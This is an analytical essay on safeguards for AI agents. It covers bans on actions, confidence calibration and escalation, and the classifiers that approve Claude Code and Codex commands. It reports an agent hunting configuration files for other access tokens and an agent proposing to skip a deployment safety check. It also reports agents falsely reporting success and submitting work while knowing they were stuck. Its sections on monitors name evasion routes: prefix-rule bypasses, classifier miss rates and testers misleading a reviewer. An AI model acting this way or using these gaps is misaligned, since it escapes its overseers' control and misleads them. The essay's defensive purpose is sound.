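Ken Kizer, who led the National Quality Forum, a US healthcare standards nonprofit, introduced the term "never event" in 2001 for shocking medical errors, such as surgery on the wrong part of the body. The term later widened to cover events that are unambiguous, serious and usually preventable, according to the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Never Events* (2019). The list of never events has 29 entries, including leaving an object inside a patient after surgery and care by someone impersonating a doctor.

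The Forum soon dropped the name because it sounded too harsh and inflexible, according to *State systems for 'serious reportable events' will require reporting, analysis* (2001), a trade publication article. It adopted "serious reportable events" instead, but Wachter, writing about the 2011 edition of the list, observed that everyone else still used the old name.

Medical errors classed as "never events" still happen. AHRQ cites an estimate that a typical hospital might have one case of wrong-site surgery every five to ten years, and another that more than 4,000 surgical never events happen in the United States each year. These events differ from other errors in the response they trigger. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, requires hospitals to investigate the root cause. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, announced in 2007 that it would stop paying the extra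 costs of many preventable errors, and since February 2009 it has paid nothing towards wrong-site surgery.

As with the medical list, a ban for agents must name an event that is easy to identify. "Changed a supplier's bank details" is clearer than "serious harm to a supplier", which people could dispute. But many of the medical entries count only if the patient dies or is seriously injured, so a hospital can apply them only afterwards. Software must recognise a banned action before it runs, so the ban has to apply whatever the outcome, as the entry for wrong-site surgery does.

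### Reasons for refusing to set a price

If the wrong change of bank details above costs $45,500 and an escalation costs $5, R is 9,100 and the action threshold is 99.989%. A team could put that threshold into the agent's settings, but it depends on a guess about how long the fraud goes unnoticed and how many suppliers it affects.

The probability of a wrong action is even less certain than the damage it would do. Fraudsters look for requests that the agent will confidently accept, so its accuracy on honest requests is a poor guide to its accuracy on fraudulent ones. Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action: overeagerness, an honest mistake about what the action affects, instructions planted by an attacker, and the model's own goals. Nobody has good estimates of how often each will occur in a new deployment. Blocking the action works against all four, so a team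 can ban it without those estimates.

A vendor has a reason for caution that a single customer may not have, because it sells the same agent to many companies. In MIL-STD-882E, a "remote" mishap is unlikely in the life of one item but "can reasonably be expected to occur" across a fleet. Suppose a vendor sells the invoice agent to 5,000 companies, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a wrong change to bank details (these figures are also invented). One company might reasonably ignore that risk, but the vendor has about a 39% chance of at least one such failure a year if the failures are independent.

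The failures probably won't be independent, because every copy of the agent has the same flaws. An email that fools one copy could fool hundreds on the same day. The average would still be one failure every two years, but the failures would come in rare, large batches that could bankrupt the vendor. A threshold based on average cost doesn't reflect that risk.

Consent also matters, because adding suppliers' losses to the cost of an error still lets the company's savings outweigh losses to people who never accepted the risk and get none of the benefit. This is a strong reason for a ban when the possible harm is serious and easy to avoid, though not for forbidding all risk to outsiders, since every delivery van imposes some. The Department of Defense partly addresses consent by requiring a representative of the users to formally agree before an official accepts a Serious or High risk, but a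 supplier has no such representative in its customer's finance department.

Legal liability is a weaker reason to forbid an action outright. *The Relevance of 'Never Events' in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (Ratkowitz and Sanfilippo, 2010) describes the medical list as complications that should never occur in a safe hospital. If a company publishes a similar list for its agent, a plaintiff may find it easier to argue that any listed event was the company's fault. A memo showing that the company had estimated the cost of the harm and gone ahead could look even worse in court. But damages and fines are costs, and a team can include them in R. Medicare's refusal to pay worked in this way, by making hospitals bear more of the cost of a never event. The law rules out treating harm as a cost to be weighed only where it prohibits the act itself.

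### The objection that no system has zero risk

A ban shouldn't be read as assigning an infinite loss to an error, because that would forbid every deployment and even forbid the company to pay invoices by hand. As R grows, the threshold 1 − 1/R approaches 100%, so an agent with any chance of causing the forbidden result could never act. Escalating wouldn't help, because human reviewers sometimes miss errors too. Both options would then have an infinite expected loss, and the formula could no longer rank them.

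Banning an action removes the agent's permission to take it but doesn't guarantee that the outcome will be unlikely. For example, a company can give its invoice agent an account that can read supplier records but can't write to them. A fraudster may still get a supplier's details changed by fooling a clerk, but the agent's account can't make the change. A technician can check this without estimating any probabilities.

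A finite cost can also justify the ban. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 invoices come with a request to change bank details, and having a person handle all 20 costs $100, or $5 each. If a wrong change costs $45,500, using a person is worth the money when the agent would get more than one request in 9,100 wrong. A team would need a very large number of test cases to show that its agent does better than that, and a team that can't show it has a financial reason for the ban.

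So choosing what to ban involves trade-offs, even if nobody writes them down. The company loses little by forbidding changes to bank details because the agent rarely needs to make them. It couldn't forbid payments on the same grounds without giving up the agent.

### When a permitted tool has the forbidden effect

Removing a permission is effective only if the agent has no other route to the same result. Replit's current documentation states that its agent cannot modify the production database. But the agent can delete a column or table in the development database, and Replit applies that change to production when the user publishes the app. For these changes, Replit relies on the user's approval instead of an outright ban. It flags changes that could remove data and offers a test on a copy of the production database. Those are good protections, but they depend on the user understanding the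 warning. Anyone who renames a column and fails to confirm the rename when publishing will lose the data in it.

At PocketOS, the agent used a token that the company had created to add and remove web domains. The token could also delete stored production data, but heise quotes the founder, Crane, as saying that nothing in the process of creating it warned of this. A list of the agent's intended permissions would not have shown the risk.

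An agent may also gain access that nobody gave it. In another incident from Anthropic's log, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. Removing write access from the invoice agent's account does little good if the agent can read a file that contains a clerk's password.

Rules that match the wording of a command can also miss variations of it. Anthropic warns that a rule requiring approval for commands that begin with "git push", which sends code to a shared server, misses the same command when the agent puts an option between the two words. A classifier that judges a command's effect can catch such variations, but it also makes mistakes. In a test Anthropic ran before it announced hard denies, the classifier let through 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. A hard deny prevents the classifier from making exceptions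 for attempts it recognises, but doesn't block attempts it misses.

The invoice agent must never cause money to go to an account that no person has verified. Even if it can't edit supplier records, it could still do this in at least three ways. It could create a second record for the same supplier, enter a different account on a single payment, or email a clerk to say that the new details have been checked. The company can close the first two routes by having the payment system reject any account that a person hasn't approved. To close the third, a clerk has to phone the supplier on a number already on file instead of trusting the agent's message. If testing finds a route still open, that is a never-ship failure, even if the agent has never used the route in practice.

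### Who may lift a ban

The agent must not be able to lift a ban on its own actions. Anthropic doesn't let the auto-mode classifier read settings from files inside a code project, because a downloaded project could otherwise include settings that grant it permissions. Claude Code has three kinds of block, which differ in who can get past them.

| Rule | What it blocks | How the action can still happen |
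|---|---|---|
| Soft deny | Force-pushes, production deployments and other listed risks | The user asks for that exact action, or adds an exception |
| Hard deny | Data exfiltration, plus anything an organisation adds | The user leaves auto mode or runs the command by hand |
| Deny rule in an organisation's managed settings | Whatever the administrator lists | The administrator changes the rule, or someone acts outside Claude Code |

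A developer's personal exception can override an organisation's soft deny, so soft denies don't set a firm boundary. Hard denies are firmer but apply only in auto mode, and a user who leaves that mode may end up with less protection than before. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. Someone who writes a custom list of hard denies can also remove the built-in ban on exfiltration by accident, by omitting the keyword that keeps the defaults. Anthropic recommends the administrator's deny rule for actions that must never run, whatever the user wants.

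AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* is more permissive. It sorts an agent's actions into those it takes alone, those it takes while notifying an operator, and those that need explicit approval. Even irreversible actions fall in the approval group, so there are no actions the agent may never perform. Approval is enough when the reviewer can tell from the request whether the action is right. But a request to change a supplier's bank details looks the same whether it comes from the supplier or a fraudster, so approving it on screen adds little protection. A person, rather than the agent, should verify the new details independently and enter them.

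Military practice is more useful on how to record exceptions. MIL-STD-882E requires the appropriate authority to accept each known risk before anyone is exposed to it, and the decision goes into a permanent record. Its risk matrix is still in use. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) lists no change to the risk tables in that year's revision, which mainly added requirements on civilian harm. US Air Force rules from May 2026 for one of its test centres require a squadron commander or director to approve even low risks, with a review of each approval every three years or whenever the system changes.

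A company could require exceptions to an agent's bans to have a named approver, a written reason and an expiry date. The approver shouldn't be the person whose deadline depends on the exception. Any exception should also lapse when the company replaces the model behind the agent, because that changes the system even if the agent's tools and instructions stay the same.

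## Whether models know when to escalate

The invoice agent's 99% threshold works only if its confidence score separates the payments it should make from those it should escalate. In the earlier example, the score split agent A's 760 payments into a safe group and a doubtful one. Two other scores for the same invoices would lead to very different costs.

| Score (invented figures) | Safe invoices | Doubtful invoices | Invoices paid | Total cost |
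|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate for each group | 99.7% | 95% | 600 | $3,000 |
| The same for every invoice | 98.7% | 98.7% | 0 | $5,000 |
| Too high, but in the right order | 99.9% | 99.5% | 760 | $6,200 |

An agent that reports 98.7% confidence for every invoice and is right 98.7% of the time is perfectly calibrated. But its score is always below the threshold for acting alone, so a person has to check every invoice. The overconfident score costs the most, but it is easier to fix. A team with enough past results could find that "99.5%" really means 95% and adjust for it. No adjustment helps when every invoice has the same score. A useful score therefore needs discrimination as well as calibration, meaning that cases the agent gets right score higher than cases it gets wrong.

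A common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure. Random scores would give 0.5. The Brier score averages the squared gap between the confidence score and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so it gets worse when either calibration or discrimination does.

In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) proves a limit on how much inaccurate estimates can add to the expected cost per case when an agent uses the cost-minimising threshold. The limit is the cost of an error multiplied by the average gap between the agent's estimate and the best estimate possible from the same signals. If an error costs $500, an average gap of one percentage point could add up to $5 per invoice, which is the price of having a person check it.

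### Where a confidence score comes from

The easiest method is to ask the model how confident it is, but how well this works depends on the model. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong (2026)* found that, in question answering, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reported an average confidence of 98.5% on 123 answers, of which 82.9% were right. Confidence of 98.5% would justify acting without review even if an error were 50 times as bad as a review, but the actual accuracy justifies it only if an error is less than about 6 times as bad. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was clean and mildly overconfident when it was buried.

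Models can also be underconfident, as Claude Opus 4.6 was on all four question types in *ConfidenceBench (2026)*, a small multiple-choice test. It still had the best Brier score among the models shown. Newer models were not always better calibrated, so a team that upgrades its model should check calibration again.

Token probabilities are another source of confidence estimates. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each candidate a probability. If the invoice agent has to answer with a single token for "pay" or "ask", the probability of that token can serve as its confidence. Confidence is harder to measure for longer answers, because the model divides its probability among many ways of wording the same thing. Shaikh points out that many hosted models provide these probabilities only after the answer is complete, or never.

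A team can also run the model several times and check whether the answers agree in meaning. This takes several times the compute, and an agent's repeated runs must stop before the action itself, or it could pay the same invoice five times. Agreement can also come from a shared mistake. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three different models predicted whether coding agents would succeed at a task. The models agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

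The last option is a separate predictor, trained on past cases to estimate the chance that the agent is right. *Agent psychometrics (2026)* does this for coding agents, using features of the task, the model and the software around the model. Training such a predictor requires cases with known correct answers, which the other methods need only for checking.

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models (2026)* notes that a model can have a good calibration score and still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never changes what it does. Researchers therefore also need to test whether models act differently when their confidence is low.

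### The thresholds models use when nobody sets one

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested this on eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families. The tasks came from records of human decisions. The models had to predict whether a guest would keep a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether crowd workers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. They used a fifth set, on moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, only as a side check.

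Each test had two turns. In the first, the model read a case and made a prediction. The case came with a hint from a simple statistical model, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 were approved. In the second turn, the model saw its prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate. With the hint, the researchers could vary how likely the prediction was to be right and see how the escalation rate changed.

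They then fitted a straight line to the escalation rates and found the accuracy at which the model escalated half the time. They call this accuracy the model's implicit threshold. Each implicit threshold corresponds to a cost ratio that would justify it.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost ratio that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
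| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

A threshold over 100% means the fitted line never drops to one half, so the model would escalate most cases even if it were certain to be right. The six models with lower thresholds would pay invoices that our company wants checked. Size doesn't predict the threshold, since the larger Qwen model was 25 points more cautious than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini was 38 points less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

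A single number doesn't fully describe how these models behave. An agent that strictly followed a threshold would switch from always escalating to never escalating at that threshold, but these models changed gradually, and some escalated more at certain higher accuracies than at lower ones.

To estimate the models' confidence in their own accuracy, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the accuracy hint from the prompt, measured how often each model escalated, and found which hinted accuracy had produced the same rate. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% against an actual 78%, but its estimates ranged from 38 points too low for some loan applications to 27 points too high for some Wikipedia comments. The method is indirect because it assumes that a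 model's confidence affects escalation in the same way as an accuracy figure in the prompt.

Overconfident models didn't always escalate less. Mixtral 8x7B estimated its own accuracy at 97%, the highest of any model, but still escalated most cases. A team that measured only the model's calibration would expect far fewer escalations.

### Giving the model the costs

The simplest remedy is to tell the model how bad errors are. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju added a sentence to the prompt saying that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, so the model should escalate when its accuracy is below 75% and act when it is above. They scored a decision as correct if it followed this rule.

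| Correct decisions | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

When Qwen reasoned without being told how to weigh wrong actions against escalations, its predictions became more accurate but it escalated less, so its decisions were no better overall. When it was also told the weighting, it had a reason to escalate and could calculate when to do so. Even in the best result, about one decision in eight was wrong. The reasoning runs used 50 cases per condition instead of 250, so their figures are less precise.

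Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, worked much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of multiplying the error rate (100% minus the accuracy given in the hint) by R and escalating if the product was above 1. The trained model scored at or near 100% at every cost ratio from 2 to 50, including on the film ratings, which were not in its training data.

This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the prompt contained the accuracy figure. The model had learned to find a number and do a short sum. When the researchers removed the figure, the score fell to about 84%. The model still did the sum correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%.

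Even the 84% figure overstates the model's ability, because when R is 2 or 50, any guess in that range leads to the same decision, and the model doesn't need to know how accurate it is. At R = 4, where the threshold falls at the edge of the range, it made the right decision only 48% to 68% of the time. An invoice agent that guessed like this would escalate every invoice. Fine-tuning can therefore teach an agent to apply a cost policy, but the team still has to supply a trustworthy probability.

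The experiment has other limits. Every task had two possible answers, and the models used no real tools, so choosing to "implement" changed nothing. An answer counted as correct if it matched what a person had done, which for the loans was the lender's decision, even if that decision was bad. Developers have since released much stronger models.

### Newer models doing real work

Kaddour and colleagues tested newer models on 100 coding tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult changes to real software. After an agent finished, a second agent running the same model inspected the result and estimated the chance that it was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex gave an average estimate of 73%, but only 35% of its solutions were correct. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77% when the actual rate was 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% when it was 27%. The gap would presumably be smaller on easier tasks. The estimates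 also barely distinguished correct solutions from incorrect ones, with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance.

Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 points and cost a little over twice as much. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered the confidence scores of good and bad work by about the same amount, so the average score became more accurate but the scores were no more useful for choosing which results to check. The other two models' scores separated good work from bad more clearly, but 100 tasks are too few to rule out chance.

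Agents may fail to escalate partly because the feedback they receive doesn't reveal some of their mistakes. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents? (2026)* describes an agent working in business-management software that almost always reported success, whether or not its result was right. Malformed requests produced error messages, but violations of company policy usually didn't. An invoice agent faces the same problem, since a bank will normally accept a payment to the wrong supplier.

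*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents ask for information they cannot find or work out. Each of its 300 programming and database tasks had three to five necessary facts removed or obscured. One task asked for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Most of the gaps became visible only once the agents had started work. The agents could ask a simulated colleague questions.

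| Model | Database: gaps resolved | Database: relevant questions | Programming: gaps resolved | Programming: relevant questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14% | 55% | 24% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23% | 54% | 27% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 36% | 36% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% | 54% | 35% | 26% |

*HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across database and programming tasks, the best result with missing information was around 30%, compared with 80% to 90% when the agents had everything they needed. The GPT models mostly went ahead on assumptions. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on database tasks, solving 91% in at least one of three attempts when given all the facts at the outset, but only 39% when it had to ask for them. On programming tasks, it missed about two thirds of the gaps in the information, and nearly three quarters of its questions were irrelevant.

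In 45% of the cases where Claude failed to follow the task's intent, it acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work without asking a question. This is a different fault from poor calibration, and a better confidence score wouldn't fix it unless something outside the model enforced the threshold for escalating.

HiL-Bench provides less evidence about unnecessary escalations. Every task left out something the agent needed, so the test can't show how often an agent interrupts people when it has everything it needs. In addition, the colleague was simulated by a language model that rejected any question outside a prepared list, and a real colleague might have found some of the rejected questions useful.

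The researchers also trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. It gained 0.3 points for a relevant question and lost 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one, with a further reward for the share of gaps it found. Both its questions and its success rate improved, and training on database tasks helped with programming tasks, and vice versa. Even without the further reward, asking raises the model's expected score whenever a question has more than a one in four chance of being relevant. A company whose staff are harder to reach might want a higher threshold.

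### A trained predictor for content moderation

If models are poor judges of their own work, another program can judge it instead. Bachar and colleagues built one for content moderation. They made the moderating model answer with a single digit, standing for "no", "yes", "the evidence is inconclusive" or "the policy is unclear", so that its token probabilities would be easy to use. They then trained a regression on past cases to predict whether each answer was right, using these probabilities, the model's stated confidence and its "inconclusive" answers.

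The two "inconclusive" answers also suggest where to send an escalation. A senior reviewer can judge a post with unclear evidence, but a gap in the policy should go to someone who can change it. An invoice agent could likewise distinguish a missing purchase order from a type of expense that the company's rules don't cover.

On 1,680 English texts, the predictor worked well. With GPT-4o mini as the moderator, its AUROC was 0.93, compared with 0.84 for the best rule that used token probabilities alone. It cut escalations from 331 to 148 out of about 900 test cases, and Bachar and colleagues report that costs fell from $132 to $38.

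The $38 figure depends on the paper's printed cost formula, which counts errors twice, as described earlier. The test set contained 150 errors. Working back from the published figures, the predictor caught about 100 of them and the token-probability rule about 103. If each error counts once, the predictor costs about $123 and the rule about $219, while never escalating costs $127. The predictor therefore found nearly as many errors as the rule with less than half the reviews, but saved only about $4 compared with never escalating. By the same arithmetic, it would have cost between $128 and $164 with each of the other six moderating models, more than having no review.

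The test isn't quite fair to the predictor, because the researchers chose its cutoff to suit their own formula. A cutoff based on corrected costs would escalate fewer cases. No review could save much either, because each one cost 64% as much as an error. The lowest review cost they tested was 40% of the cost of an error (an R of 2.5), so the results are weak evidence about an agent whose errors cost 100 times as much as a review.

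On a second dataset, of 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, the predictor improved AUROC for some models and reduced it for others, from 0.75 to 0.68 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. That test set contained only 45 errors, so some of the variation may be chance. Most of the researchers work at Zefr, a brand-safety company, and the models they tested are now old.

They also found that making the moderator reason step by step inflated its confidence and harmed calibration, so they left reasoning out. This seems to conflict with DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's results, but their prompt supplied the accuracy and the costs. Reasoning may help a model calculate with figures it has been given, but make it overconfident when it has none.

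### Handing over partway through an answer

Shaikh has a small model hand over to a larger one as soon as the small model's answer looks likely to fail, whereas the moderation predictor waits for a finished answer. At each token, a predictor updates its estimate of the small model's chance of success, and the small model hands over if the estimate falls below a threshold. The threshold takes into account the larger model's errors and the cost of finishing the answer. In principle, the best rule also includes the value of waiting, because the next few tokens may make it clear, for very little money, whether the small model will succeed.

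Shaikh tested a simpler version with one fixed threshold on 257 short programming tasks. The small model, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, solved 62.3% of them alone, and the 7B version solved 80.9%. When the small model could hand tasks over to the larger one, the pair solved 74.7%. The small model handed over 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through its answer. The pair produced slightly fewer tokens than the small model alone, and 30% fewer than a system that finished every answer before deciding whether to hand over.

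That comparison counts tokens from both models equally. The larger model has nearly five times as many parameters, so each of its tokens takes more compute, while the savings come from cutting short the smaller model's answers. The improvement in accuracy therefore probably required extra compute, and the advantage over waiting for a full answer is likely to be smaller than 30%. The test also used only one pair of old models and one run.

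Early handover is also less reliable. Shaikh's predictor had an AUROC of 0.51 at the start of an answer, no better than chance, and reached 0.76 only near the end. It still did better than the coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues asked to estimate their own chance of success as they worked. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, on tasks that succeeded as well as on those that failed. Shaikh's predictor may have done better because it learned from past results, but its tasks were also much shorter.

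No threshold helps when a wrong answer produces the same signals as a right one. In a simulation, Shaikh made a growing share of failures look like successes. As that share rose to 30%, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The escalation rate also fell, from 47% to 37%, so a team that watched only escalations would have thought the agent was improving.

Shaikh's larger model can also restart from the original question, but a person taking over from an agent often can't. If the invoice agent stops after paying half of a batch, someone first has to work out which suppliers have been paid. An agent with real tools therefore needs to stop between complete actions and pass on a list of what it has already done.

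## Automatic approval checks in coding agents

A developer who had to approve every command a coding agent runs would lose most of the time the agent saves. Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code and OpenAI's Auto-review for Codex use a separate model to decide whether to approve commands, so the agent doesn't judge its own work. Both companies have published error rates, and those for auto mode are detailed enough to work out how harmful a wrongly approved action would have to be before the design was no longer worthwhile.

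### One command through auto mode

Suppose a user asks Claude Code to deploy a new version of a website. The agent first reads the deployment script. It does this immediately, because reading can't change anything and is on a fixed allowlist with actions such as searching files. Users can add rules that allow particular commands, such as running a project's tests, but auto mode suspends any rule it recognises as broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code.

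The agent then corrects a setting in a file inside the project. Auto mode allows such edits without a check, because checking each one would slow routine coding and developers can review the edits through version control.

Next, the agent runs the deployment, which fails a safety check the site's owners added. The agent proposes rerunning it with an option that skips the check, as an agent did in one incident Anthropic logged. This command goes to auto mode's classifier, as do web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

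The classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch, has two stages. The first is a fast filter that outputs a single token, yes or no, and is instructed to err towards blocking. If the filter doesn't flag the command, the command runs. If it does, the second stage reasons step by step about the same material before deciding. It compares the command with more than twenty block rules, looks for exceptions, and then considers what the user asked for. Here the user asked for a deployment but never mentioned skipping the safety check, so the classifier should block the command.

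The agent receives the refusal with a reason and an instruction to look for a safer path. It might then fix the fault the safety check found and deploy normally, without the user having to step in. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and brings in the user. If it is running unattended, it ends the process instead. The limit is there in case an overeager or compromised agent keeps pushing towards something the user wouldn't want.

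The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve a bad command, and removes tool results because a web page or file may contain instructions planted by an attacker. A separate probe scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious ones. The classifier did worse on Anthropic's test of overeager actions when engineers put the explanations and results back in. When it saw only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

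Because of the restriction, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up.

### The price of fewer false blocks

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for the fast filter alone and for both stages together.

| Test set | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | False block rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
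| 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage reviews only the actions the filter has flagged, so it can only release some of them. It releases about 95% of the acceptable ones and about 11% of the dangerous ones. This removes nearly all the friction but more than doubles the miss rate on overeager actions.

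Whether that is a good trade depends on how common dangerous actions are. Let q be the share of actions that are dangerous. For the average action, the reasoning stage removes 0.081 × (1 − q) false blocks and adds 0.104 × q misses. It therefore reduces total cost only while

cost of a miss / cost of a false block < (0.081 / 0.104) × (1 − q) / q

| Share of actions that are dangerous (assumed) | The reasoning stage pays while a miss costs less than |
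|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 7 false blocks |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 780 false blocks |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 7,800 false blocks |

The invoice agent belongs in the top row, since 100 of its 1,000 invoices need a person. If a payment check had the same error rates as auto mode and sent every blocked payment to a reviewer, the reasoning stage would save about $365 in reviews but let through about $5,200 in wrong payments. That company should use only the fast filter. Coding is different because most agent actions are harmless, so a filter that wrongly stops one harmless action in twelve creates a lot of work for each dangerous action it catches.

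These break-even points are rough. The shares in the table are assumptions, since Anthropic hasn't published how often its agents attempt something dangerous. The false block rate comes from ordinary work and the miss rate from a small, hand-picked set, and combining them assumes that the dangerous actions in ordinary work resemble the ones in that set. If they looked more like the synthetic leaks, the break-even point at 1 in 1,000 would be about 2,100 false blocks instead of 780. The 52 overeager actions are also ones that somebody noticed, either because an employee refused them at the time or because they came up in a later review. Any that nobody noticed are missing, and those might be harder for a classifier too. (Oddly, 6.6% of 52 isn't a whole number of actions, so that figure may be an average over several runs.)

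People tend to stop trusting alarms that are nearly always false. Under the same assumptions, if 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, about one in 90 of the fast filter's blocks would be justified, compared with about one in six from both stages together.

### What a false block costs

A false block in auto mode usually only makes the agent retry, which uses some computing and perhaps a little time. A permission prompt is more disruptive because it interrupts someone and holds up the agent until they answer.

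Suppose an interruption costs $5, as in the invoice agent example, and a retry costs 10 cents. Both figures are invented. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous and every false block interrupts someone, the reasoning stage saves money as long as a missed dangerous action costs less than about $3,900. If every false block costs only a retry, that limit drops to $78. Many coding mistakes cost more than $78, so cheap retries seem to be a reason to block more actions and to drop the stage that makes auto mode lenient.

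But retries are only a minor burden if blocks are rare. With the fast filter alone, an agent doing ordinary work would reach its 20th false block after about 235 actions, and the user would be back to answering prompts. With both stages, it would take about 5,000 actions. A blocked agent may also settle for a worse way of doing the job or leave part of it undone, and neither would show up as an interruption. Users can also switch auto mode off, which removes the check entirely. I would guess that this last problem matters most, though it is also the hardest to measure.

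### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex works in a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can edit certain folders and run commands but has no network access by default. It can do anything the sandbox allows without review. To do anything else, such as download something or change a file elsewhere, it has to ask, and Auto-review sends that request to a second Codex agent instead of a person.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of Auto-review's use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. Codex continued by a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Under manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone, so Auto-review cut interruptions by a factor of about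 240. The other 9,280 actions needed no decision from anyone because they stayed in the sandbox.

OpenAI's reviewer sees more than Anthropic's classifier does. According to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, it usually sees the user's requests, the agent's visible messages and the results of the agent's tools, but not the agent's private reasoning. It can also look things up, though it rarely does. The extra material gives it a better chance of identifying where a job name came from, but also exposes it to anything an attacker has planted in a file. The two companies have made opposite choices, and neither has published a test that would settle which is better.

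Codex also counts denials differently from Claude Code, interrupting the agent after three in a row or after 10 in the last 50 reviews within one turn. Claude Code's limit of 20 covers the whole session, so a long enough session will reach it through occasional false blocks alone. Codex's limit depends on the recent rate of denials, which seems better suited to an agent that works overnight.

A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewer takes the approval into account but can still refuse if OpenAI's policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

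To test for misses, OpenAI built synthetic cases in which an agent oversteps by transferring data, weakening security or doing something irreversible. The reviewer caught 90.3% of them. It caught 99.3% of synthetic attacks that used planted instructions to run hostile code, steal secrets or upload files. When OpenAI added attacks that deleted or tampered with data, the figure fell to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer allowed most of the added attacks because the damage wasn't serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. They may be right, but OpenAI is judging its own system's misses, so the assessment isn't independent.

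Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and that the reviewer does not monitor what happens inside the sandbox. They advise against treating it as a guarantee of security or as protection against a model that is deliberately hiding its intentions.

### Why the two companies' figures can't be ranked

| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that get a check | Those outside the allowlist, users' own rules and in-project edits | Requests to go beyond the sandbox |
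| False block rate | 0.4% of 10,000 employee actions | 0.9% of requests that OpenAI users had approved |
| Miss rate | 17% of 52 real overeager actions | 9.7% of synthetic overeager cases |

OpenAI's 0.9% covers only requests to leave the sandbox, which are the doubtful cases. As a share of all Codex actions, the figure is 0.07%, well below Anthropic's 0.4%. Either denominator is valid, but the choice reverses the ranking of the two systems, so these figures don't establish that auto mode blocks less or that Auto-review catches more.

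The miss rates are even harder to compare. Anthropic's come from actions its agents really attempted, while OpenAI's come from cases its staff generated. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of the real overeager actions but only 5.7% of the synthetic leaks. This comparison is loose because the two sets involve different kinds of danger, but it suggests that a miss rate can vary widely with the test set, so a lower miss rate on synthetic cases is weak evidence of a better check.

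A fair comparison would run both checks on the same cases, which is hard to do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an independent study of approval checks, tested auto mode but left out Auto-review. In the default sandbox, most of the harms in the study's test would never have reached OpenAI's reviewer, and a matched comparison would have required changing the sandbox's policy.

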